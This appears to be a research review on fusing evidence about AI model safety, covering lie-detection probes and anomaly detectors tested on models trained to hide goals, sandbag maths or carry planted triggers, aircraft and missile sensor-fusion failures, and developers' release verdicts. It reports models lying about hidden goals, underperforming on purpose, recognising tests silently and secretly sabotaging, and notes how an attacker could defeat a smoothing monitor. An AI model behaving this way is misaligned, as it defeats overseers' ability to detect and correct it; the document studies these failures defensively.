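| Language model that reads the written reasoning | | 0.82 | |

The last detector had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. They concluded that no current detector can support a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". They think a detector could more plausibly serve as one tool among several, which is the use that matters for fusion.

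In the first row, the balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely better than guessing, but the AUROC of 0.75 is clearly better. The two can differ because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers, so a detector can score well even if its threshold is in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary instructions, and most of the test answers, honest or not, probably fell on the same side of it, so part of the failure was in the calibration. A similar problem had inflated the earlier results of a well-known deception probe. When Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold code, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate dropped from at least 96% to 73.2%.

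### A larger training set and a wider probe

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on seven of the same models. The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. For example, a model gives a false answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes. The researchers didn't need a theory of what the model believes to create such lies, so they could produce them in bulk. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer, whereas earlier probes usually read one layer.

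The researchers trained an eighth model themselves, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. Each probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals that other models had. Before applying the probes, the researchers removed the written reasoning from each transcript and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The table also shows a simple alternative, in which they ask the model the same question and compare the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie.

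| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | AUROC from asking the model | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
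| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Getting English maths questions wrong | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. A simpler method, reading the probabilities behind the model's answer, did about as well overall, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. This method needs no training data, and the probabilities can show that a model lied even when its answer denies it.

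The last column matters more for a decision. The probe ranked the self-promoting model's lies well but caught only 17% of them at a strict threshold. Across the eight models, median recall was 40% at a 2% false-positive rate, a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. Cooney and colleagues' better probe reached 0.65, so at a strict threshold the two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest. The later thresholds also came from each model's own honest denials, and a real auditor would not know which denials were honest.

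In a closer comparison on the seven shared models, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the older one 0.75. Simple single-layer probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the wider probe accounts for between half and all of the gap. The studies also used different training data, questions and honest examples, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. In this comparison, their probe also read transcripts that still contained the written reasoning, where the model states its secret.

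### The maths model and the Bird Labs model

The probe did worst on the maths model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't fully believe it has the habit of underperforming. In its reasoning, it tends to write "I am trained to underperform", whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle also did worst on this model. When the researchers put a maths question and the model's own deliberately poor answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

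This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The honest denials in the second experiment followed questions on other subjects, so the probe might have responded to the bad maths answer instead of the lie about it. Cooney and colleagues had also found that, when given new maths questions, these models nearly always reason about underperforming, which suggests that they learned the habit fairly thoroughly. If researchers can explain every miss by saying the model didn't really believe its secret, no result could count against the probe.

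The probe's results on the Bird Labs model depended on the customer's tier, which is a problem for anyone judging the whole model. A line in the model's instructions gives the tier. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors for enterprise customers, and in none for free users. When the researchers asked about the goal under the enterprise setting, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. Under the free setting, it flagged only 2% of the denials, and its AUROC fell from 99.7% to 75%.

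The probe may have been right both times. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona, the character the model adopts for those users, has no hidden goal and so tells the truth when it denies one. A company that questioned the model a thousand times as a free user would find no hidden goal each time. Those results would be correct for those exchanges, but the company would learn almost nothing about how the model treats paying customers. Adding detectors would help only if some of them were run in the paid-tier setting.

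Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The agents were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the user's. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% in one test environment and 98.0% in another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitor. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on one agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built from Kimi K3. These agents had explicit instructions to misbehave, so the result is better evidence about catching sabotage in progress than about finding a dormant goal.

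### Anomaly detectors

The evidence on anomaly detectors is limited. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned the normal range of activations from easy, correctly answered questions, then scored harder questions with names from either list. No detector worked on every model and task. One averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Outside arithmetic, the average scores on Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

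Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others, and the scores of two detectors had a correlation of 0.97. A second anomaly detector that uses the same activations would therefore probably add little to the first.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it the suspect's normal processing, but the training doesn't include whatever triggers the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. On eight models with planted triggers, they scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant prompts. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

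This gives an auditor a useful list of prompts to read, but some prompt always ranks first, even for a harmless model, so a developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether there is anything to find. The researchers also included a few groups of test prompts chosen for being close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some prompts like these.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.98 on language models with several types of planted trigger, including cases where the training that plants the trigger also hides it from detectors that read activations. Most of the paper concerns image models. None of these experiments shows how often a detector would flag an unsafe model or how often it would flag a safe one, the two rates that the running example assumes for its anomaly alarm.

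### What a planted defect can stand for

All these recall figures come from defects that somebody chose and trained into a model. Smith and colleagues explain why that matters using a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, whether or not it needs to go out. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Developers worry most about the poker player's kind of deception, because a model capable of it could adapt to whatever test they use. Ordinary training shapes what a model does, and may produce only a learned habit like the dog's.

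To tell deliberate deception from habit, researchers can change what the other party appears to believe. If a dog keeps whining after its owner has plainly stopped believing it, the dog is probably acting from habit. Such experiments are difficult with a model trained to conceal its belief, because researchers cannot check the belief by asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that also affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender, which affects a French translation.

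Cooney and colleagues acknowledge another circularity. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that can be detected in some way. In both their study and that of Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal lies were included only if the model's written reasoning revealed them. Both studies would therefore exclude a model that hid a goal without ever writing it down, which might be the model a developer most needs to catch.

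A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from different models. It caught only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. In the lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A reversed probe is worse for a combined judgement than a useless one, because its alarm is evidence of honesty, but anyone applying Bayes' rule on the assumption that the probe works would count it as evidence of lying.

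Planted defects are still the best way to compare tools, and a miss reveals at least one way a tool can fail. Successes are harder to generalise to defects that arose on their own. Developers could therefore apply Bayes' rule twice, once with the tool's average recall across several planting methods and once with its lowest, and see whether the decision changes.

Researchers can also test probes on faults that nobody planted for the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models are known to make false statements. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. But the researchers kept only the answers that another language model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

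## Failures of sensor fusion in aircraft, missile defence and self-driving cars

Aircraft makers and armed forces have relied on combined sensor readings for decades. When a combination fails badly, official investigators often publish each sensor's readings and what the computers did with them. Their reports describe systems in use that had passed their tests, whereas most AI experiments so far have tested detectors on cases that researchers prepared.

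### Two frozen sensors against a working one

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T left Perpignan in France so that its pilots could check the aircraft, an Airbus A320, before returning it to its owner. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which it meets the aircraft. If that angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The A320's computers use the sensors' readings to stop pilots from raising the angle that far.

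Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. According to the French investigators' findings, which Albright (2016) reproduces, water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. Both vanes stuck at almost the same moment, at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. Because their readings agreed, the monitoring system raised no alert.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to test whether the automatic protections would work, at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000. The protections depended on the frozen sensors and never came on. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes the warning to the third sensor, which was still working. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died. Besides the frozen sensors, the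 investigators blamed the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it.

A similar fault occurred in November 2014 on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board. The German air accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) describes the voting rule. The flight computers averaged the angles from all three sensors and rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from the average. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers calculated with only those two. The third was there to help identify a faulty sensor.

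This rule can reject the working sensor when the other two share a fault. Suppose two sensors freeze at s and the working one reads s + d. The average is s + d/3, so each frozen sensor is d/3 away from it and the working sensor is 2d/3 away. As d grows, the working sensor therefore always crosses the rejection threshold first.

On the A321, the angle at which the protections activated fell as the aircraft's Mach number rose, until it dropped below the frozen reading. The computers calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the captain stopped the dive by pulling the stick fully back. The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the dive began, and a fault message identified that sensor as the problem. The crew switched off its data unit, which did not help, and switched it on again. Technicians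 on the ground then looked at the readings from all three sensors and suspected that the other two had frozen. The crew switched off the data unit for one of those two sensors, which restored normal handling, and the aircraft landed safely.

Both cases violated the assumption that two sensors would not develop the same fault together. Engineers call such a shared fault a common-cause failure. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures were independent, at least two sensors would fail on about 3 flights in a million. If a careless rinse or severe icing also disabled two sensors on one flight in 20,000, the figure would rise to about 53 in a million, although each sensor on its own would still seem almost as reliable as before. Marzullo's guarantee for combining intervals also does not apply when two of the three sensors are faulty, because it requires fewer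 than half to be faulty.

Adding more sensors of the same kind does little to prevent failures with a shared cause. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (Raab and Fezans, 2024), from the German aerospace centre DLR, compares the vanes with other kinds of measurement. One check uses the aircraft's inertial system, which measures its movement without touching the outside air. In nearly level flight, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. When the stall warning sounded on flight 888T, the nose was 18.6 degrees up and the aircraft was losing only about 4 feet a second. That implies an angle of attack of about 20 degrees, while the two frozen sensors still read about 4 degrees.

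The inertial check takes no account of wind and can raise false alarms. Flight 888T had another independent check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. The two estimates disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message telling the crew to check the weight, but nobody noticed it.

Peter Lemme, an avionics engineer, argues in Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) that each sensor should first have to pass its own tests. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and a third can break the tie, but two bad sensors can still outvote a good one. He applies this to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor started the chain of events. On the Lion Air flight, the error in the captain's sensor was so large that a simple test could have detected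 it before take-off. Lemme thinks a third sensor without such tests might even make the system less dependable.

Airbus later improved the monitoring. A US Department of Transportation rule requires A320-family aircraft to use software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including when several are blocked at once.

An AI developer would recreate this arrangement by letting two text classifiers trained on the same labels outvote a probe. Given the measured error correlations among AI judges, the classifiers would be quite likely to make the same mistake. Unlike ice, a model that recognises a test could make several evaluations agree specifically when someone is checking.

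### The gap in Qantas 72's filter

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a different fault caused an Airbus A330 to dive twice off the coast of Western Australia. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, while the other two worked correctly. Two minutes later the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack values by pushing the nose down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, records injuries to at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, twelve of them serious.

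The faulty unit had probably labelled the value of some other measurement as an angle of attack. To filter out false values, the flight computers compared each unit's angle with the median of the three about 20 times a second. For flying the aircraft, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2, whose sensors were on opposite sides of the nose, because averaging reduced errors from sideways airflow.

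If one of those two strayed too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current one. They rejected a unit altogether only if it disagreed continuously for more than a second. A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the computers returned to the current average. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could use it, and neither spike lasted long enough for them to reject the unit.

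For example, if the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 spikes to 50, the average of units 1 and 2 is 26 degrees, but the median of all three is still 2. The two good units provided enough information to ignore the bad one, but the algorithm didn't use that information when it mattered. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit could not affect it.

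The designers had allowed for single short errors and for long ones, but not for a series of short ones with that spacing. An AI monitor that smooths a probe's score to avoid false alarms also relies on an assumption about how long harmful activity lasts. The aircraft unit produced the dangerous spacing by accident, but an attacker could try different patterns to look for a spacing that defeats the monitor.

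### Losing the history of an object

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, in time to act, but it kept changing its classification of what it had detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US safety board's final report on the crash.

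The system labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and used the label to predict where she would go. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions in its prediction, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crossing.

Her earlier positions were the best evidence of what she was about to do. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. Several measurements over that time show that the object is crossing the road, whether it is labelled a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown, while a single measurement after each change of label shows only where it is.

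Uber's system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because false alarms had been causing unnecessary braking, so only 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended. The human operator was supposed to step in, but WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that police found she had been watching a television show. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called these failures symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

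The fusion error was to discard old measurements because of a new label. An AI company could make the same mistake with an agent's record by filing one odd event as a software bug, the next as user misuse and a third as a test artefact, and judging each one alone. Suppose five such events are conditionally independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2. With the running example's base rate of 2%, each event alone gives a 3.9% probability that the model is unsafe, which is below the 7.7% threshold for escalation. Together, the five events have a likelihood ratio of 32 and give a probability of 39.5%.

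A pedestrian is still the same object after a self-driving car changes her label, but retraining can change the model itself. Evidence about an earlier version may therefore deserve less weight, though it should seldom be ignored entirely.

### Patriot and the meaning of silence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March local time, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile.

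A Patriot battery combined a target's radar track with its reply, or lack of one, to a coded radio signal. Friendly aircraft are supposed to reply automatically through a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), but the Tornado's IFF had failed. The British inquiry also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering many types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's track met these criteria, and the missing reply seemed to confirm the match.

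The battery that fired on the Tornado could not easily get the additional information available elsewhere. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the whole air defence network. The big systems lacked the links to share and match their tracks, though commanders tended to assume they were doing so.

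The operators were also poorly placed to correct the computer. The Defense Science Board found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software, an approach that made sense against heavy missile attacks. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at tracking aircraft. The Register (2004) reports that the British defence ministry described the troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology.

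Conditions in Iraq were very different from a heavy missile attack. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy targets at 4,000 to 1. At those prior odds, a missing IFF answer is weak evidence that a target is a missile. Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and that missiles never answer. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a missile. A matching radar track would need a further ratio of 200 to make the odds even, and broad criteria make that harder to achieve. Asking again would add little if the aircraft's equipment was broken, because the second silence would have the same cause as the first.

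If we count only the two aircraft lost and the nine ballistic missiles, 2 of the 11 targets were friendly. The error rate sounds excellent when measured against the 41,000 sorties, at about 1 in 20,500. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the IFF system, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control.

An AI company would take a similar risk if it automatically suspended every account that a misuse classifier flagged, because harmless users vastly outnumber harmful ones. It would usually have much more time to decide than the Patriot crew, who had about a minute, because it can pause an account and have someone read the exchange before making the suspension permanent.

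### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported that the Soviet Union was attacking with nuclear missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone him when he learned it was a false alarm. The GAO, the US government's audit office, traced the warning to test data that had entered the live system by mistake.

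Three more false warnings followed within two weeks in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to the president, traces all three to a multiplexer that handled outgoing messages at NORAD. The warning on 28 May lasted six seconds, but the one on 3 June lasted about 30 minutes, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error, but when it recurred on 6 June, the new software did not identify it immediately.

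The sensors had worked correctly in all of these cases. NORAD regularly tested its communication lines with messages in the same format as a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty chip, which cost 46 cents according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, replaced the zeros with other digits. Command posts therefore received reports of an attack that no satellite or radar had detected.

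During the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, the officers on duty checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no launch. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reviewed these events for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the faulty component. Comparing the screens at several command posts would have been a weaker test because the posts all received messages from NORAD.

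For an AI developer, the equivalent is a dashboard that combines many sources into one risk score. Someone could mistakenly add results from a deliberately unsafe test model to a real model's file, and a reviewer could find the error only by opening the original transcripts. However, a model's hidden goal may leave no trace in those transcripts, whereas a missile launch produces heat that a satellite can detect whatever the attacker intends.

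NORAD's success also depended on the error being a false alarm. Officers who see hundreds of missiles on a screen have good reason to check, but the crew of flight 888T saw normal readings and had no reason to. An AI company that investigates only its alarms would catch false alarms but miss problems behind falsely clean results. To catch those, it would also have to check a random sample of its clean results against the raw evidence.

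### Doing worse than the best source

Fusion can fail even when no part is broken. In *Robust Sensor Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro (1998) studied computers that recognise speech from sound and the speaker's lip movements. They called it catastrophic fusion when the combined system does worse than one of its parts would alone. They found that a part's influence on the result tends to grow when conditions no longer match the assumptions built into that part.

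An invented example shows how this happens. A system must decide which of two words, A or B, somebody said. The sound and the lips each produce a number that averages +1 for A and −1 for B, with a variance of 1. For a source like this, the log likelihood ratio in favour of A is 2x, where x is its reading, so the system simply adds the two readings and chooses A if the total is above zero. Then background noise raises the variance of the sound reading from 1 to 10, and nobody tells the system:

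| Method | Correct in quiet | Correct in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lips alone | 84% | 84% |
| Sound alone | 84% | 62% |
| Both, equally weighted | 92% | 73% |
| Both, with the sound at one-tenth weight | 86% | 85% |

In noisy conditions, adding the sound lowers accuracy from 84% to 73%. The correct log likelihood ratio for the sound is then 0.2x, but the system still uses 2x. Noise also makes extreme readings more common, so the sound's contribution tends to be larger when the sound is less reliable.

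Movellan and Mineiro proposed that each part of the system allow for several explanations of its reading, including a change in conditions. In a simple version, the system finds the noise level that best explains the reading for each possible word, without going below the normal level. An audio reading of 6 would ordinarily favour A by e¹², or about 163,000 to 1. A variance of 25 best explains the reading if the word was A, and 49 if it was B. With those variances, the likelihood ratio falls to 7/5, or 1.4, so the system treats such an extreme reading mostly as evidence of noise.

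David Hall and Alan Steinberg, two experienced data-fusion engineers, list several "dirty secrets" of their field: a fused answer may be worse than the best sensor's, later processing cannot make up for earlier errors, and there is never enough training data. Their advice focuses more on the quality of the inputs than on the choice of algorithm, and the accidents largely support it. For example, when two angle-of-attack vanes had frozen, no method of combining their readings could have recovered the true angle of attack without other information.

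Anthropic's misuse detector, which weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45, could be vulnerable to the same effect. In an invented example, an unfamiliar but harmless text gets a probe score of +12, which is far too high, and a sensible classifier score of −5. The weighted total is +4.35, which corresponds to a 98.7% probability of harm. Limiting each score to between −4 and +4 would reduce the total to +0.4 and the probability to 60%. Nobody has reported that this happens in Anthropic's system.

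A sound engineer can measure background noise with a second microphone, but an AI developer has no equally direct way to measure how much a text differs from a probe's training data. An anomaly detector is the closest substitute, but it often uses the same activations as the probe.

### How far the comparison with sensors goes

Engineers know a great deal about how an angle-of-attack vane can fail. They can cool it, soak it in water, feed it false signals and measure the error each time. They can also take it apart after an incident, though this doesn't always reveal the cause. When the manufacturer examined the three sensors from the A321, it found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why two had stuck. But the errors of a probe on an AI model depend on the texts people send and on how the model has changed since the probe was trained, so an error rate measured last month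 may not apply today.

An unrealistic test of a vane can mislead engineers even though the vane can't detect that it is being tested. The investigators of flight 888T found that suppliers had tested the sensors' waterproofing with an installation different from the aircraft's, although they concluded that this did not contribute to the accident. Engineers can correct such a difference once and expect the correction to last, but if an AI model adapts to signs of a test, a correction may stop working as soon as the model learns to recognise the new test.

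The accidents also give a biased picture of sensor fusion, because investigators do not write accident reports about airliners that correctly reject a faulty sensor and land normally. The accidents show some ways that combining evidence can fail, but they do not show how common each failure is or that a single source would have been safer.

The Qantas case is the only one of these whose report gives a useful denominator. The ATSB knew of one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. If such dives happen at random, one case is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 5 million hours to one in about 1.1 billion. Even that much flight experience leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

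AI developers have far less experience to draw on. Suppose a flaw in a company's method of combining evidence led to one wrong release decision in 100. After 30 decisions, there would still be a 74% chance that the flaw had never caused a mistake.

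## How AI developers reach a verdict on a model

AI developers have so few past decisions to learn from that they rely mostly on written argument. They publish their arguments in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which set out the case for an overall judgement of the danger. The evidence resembles the four sources in the running example, but developers usually state the conclusion in words such as "very low", without the base rate or error rates a reader would need to recompute it.

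Most verdicts answer two separate questions. The first is whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the second is whether it would cause harm without anyone asking it to, which developers treat as a matter of alignment. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, "High" and "Critical", and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as at release. Crossing a threshold seldom rules out a release, but the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough.

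Developers also judge a model more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and public release, with different safeguards at each stage. After an alignment review, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It published its assessment of the model's alignment risk six weeks later.

Company insiders make the final decision. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning levels, followed by more expensive expert studies where needed. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, under the policy in force that year, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Google (2026) describes launch reviews and internal governance forums.

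### Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes how people were using the model, experience with earlier models, checks on the training environments and monitoring of the training data. Anthropic also examined abilities a misaligned model would need to stay hidden, such as reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

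Those ability tests are relevant to the running example's assumption that 60% of unsafe models pass the behavioural evaluation. An unsafe model that cannot keep a secret should pass less often, so measuring how well a model keeps secrets helps estimate how strongly a pass suggests that it is safe.

Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview if there had been any. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, questioned this. The dispute is about recall, the share of misaligned models that the assessment would catch. With the invented base rate of 2% used earlier, if the assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models and never flags a sound one, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.2%. If it would catch only half, the probability is still 1%.

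Redwood Research thought that current assessments were not yet critical, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. On that view, the verdict rests mostly on the low base rate of catastrophe and only a little on the tests. This may be reasonable for one model, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, since the base rate is low partly because of what models cannot do.

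The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic judged the model's risk of serious harm from misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", though it also considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. Both can be true because the damage from a mistake grows with a model's abilities. Suppose an older model has a 6% chance of being unsafe, and missing the danger would be 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for escalation is then 1/13, or 7.7%, so the model is not escalated. If its successor has only a 4% chance of being unsafe but a miss would be 30 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/31, or 3.2%, and the successor is escalated even though it is less likely to be unsafe.

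Whether a model suspects it is being tested affects how much weight the evidence from behavioural tests can bear. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that read the model's internals indicated that it suspected a test, but did not write this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. A search of only the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

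If 1,000 tests had produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%. Discarding the 290 suspect tests would raise that limit only to 0.42%, which is a small loss if those tests are a random sample of the 1,000. The loss is serious if they include most of the tests that tempt the model to sabotage something.

Three days after publication, Anthropic also revised the update to clarify that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version might have thought that the full system had withstood the attacks.

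### A biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

The biology evidence for Mythos Preview consisted of expert red-teaming, several automated tests and two uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. One trial concerned a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic scenario.

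Small uplift trials can easily miss a real effect. In an invented example, 20% of participants succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, so the model doubles their chances:

| Participants in each group | Chance that the trial detects the effect | Likelihood ratio of "no significant effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 0.73 |
| 80 | 81% | 0.20 |

The trial with 20 people in each group would probably find nothing even if the model did provide uplift, so its negative result would hardly change anyone's mind. A negative result from the larger trial would be strong evidence against uplift. A system card that reports only "no significant uplift" omits the sample size, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

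Novel weapons are even harder to test for. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which experts try to build one, so testers have to use safer tasks that call for similar skills. Poor performance on these tasks is fairly reassuring, but if a model does well, experts still have to judge whether the skills would carry over to building a weapon.

A developer can place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe or on showing that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established this. In Dempster-Shafer terms, Anthropic acted on the plausibility of danger rather than on belief in it. A rule requiring proof that the model had reached the threshold could have led to the opposite decision on the same evidence.

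The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt concerns the next model more than this one. Suppose successive models score 40, 46 and 52 on a test with a threshold of 70. A developer extending the trend would expect at least two more releases below the threshold, and might set an early warning at 60. If the next model instead scored 20 points higher, it would pass both levels at once. The developer would find out only by testing the finished model, which might already be in internal use.

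### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI also acted before it was sure of a model's risk level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a break-in by other models in July. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large training run restarted on 28 August, once new requirements were in place.

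By the release on 3 September, OpenAI no longer said only that GPT-6 Astra "might" reach "Critical". *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI says that a suitably equipped Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

Independent evidence came three months later, on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Both models broke into Zero Energy unaided in every completed run, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

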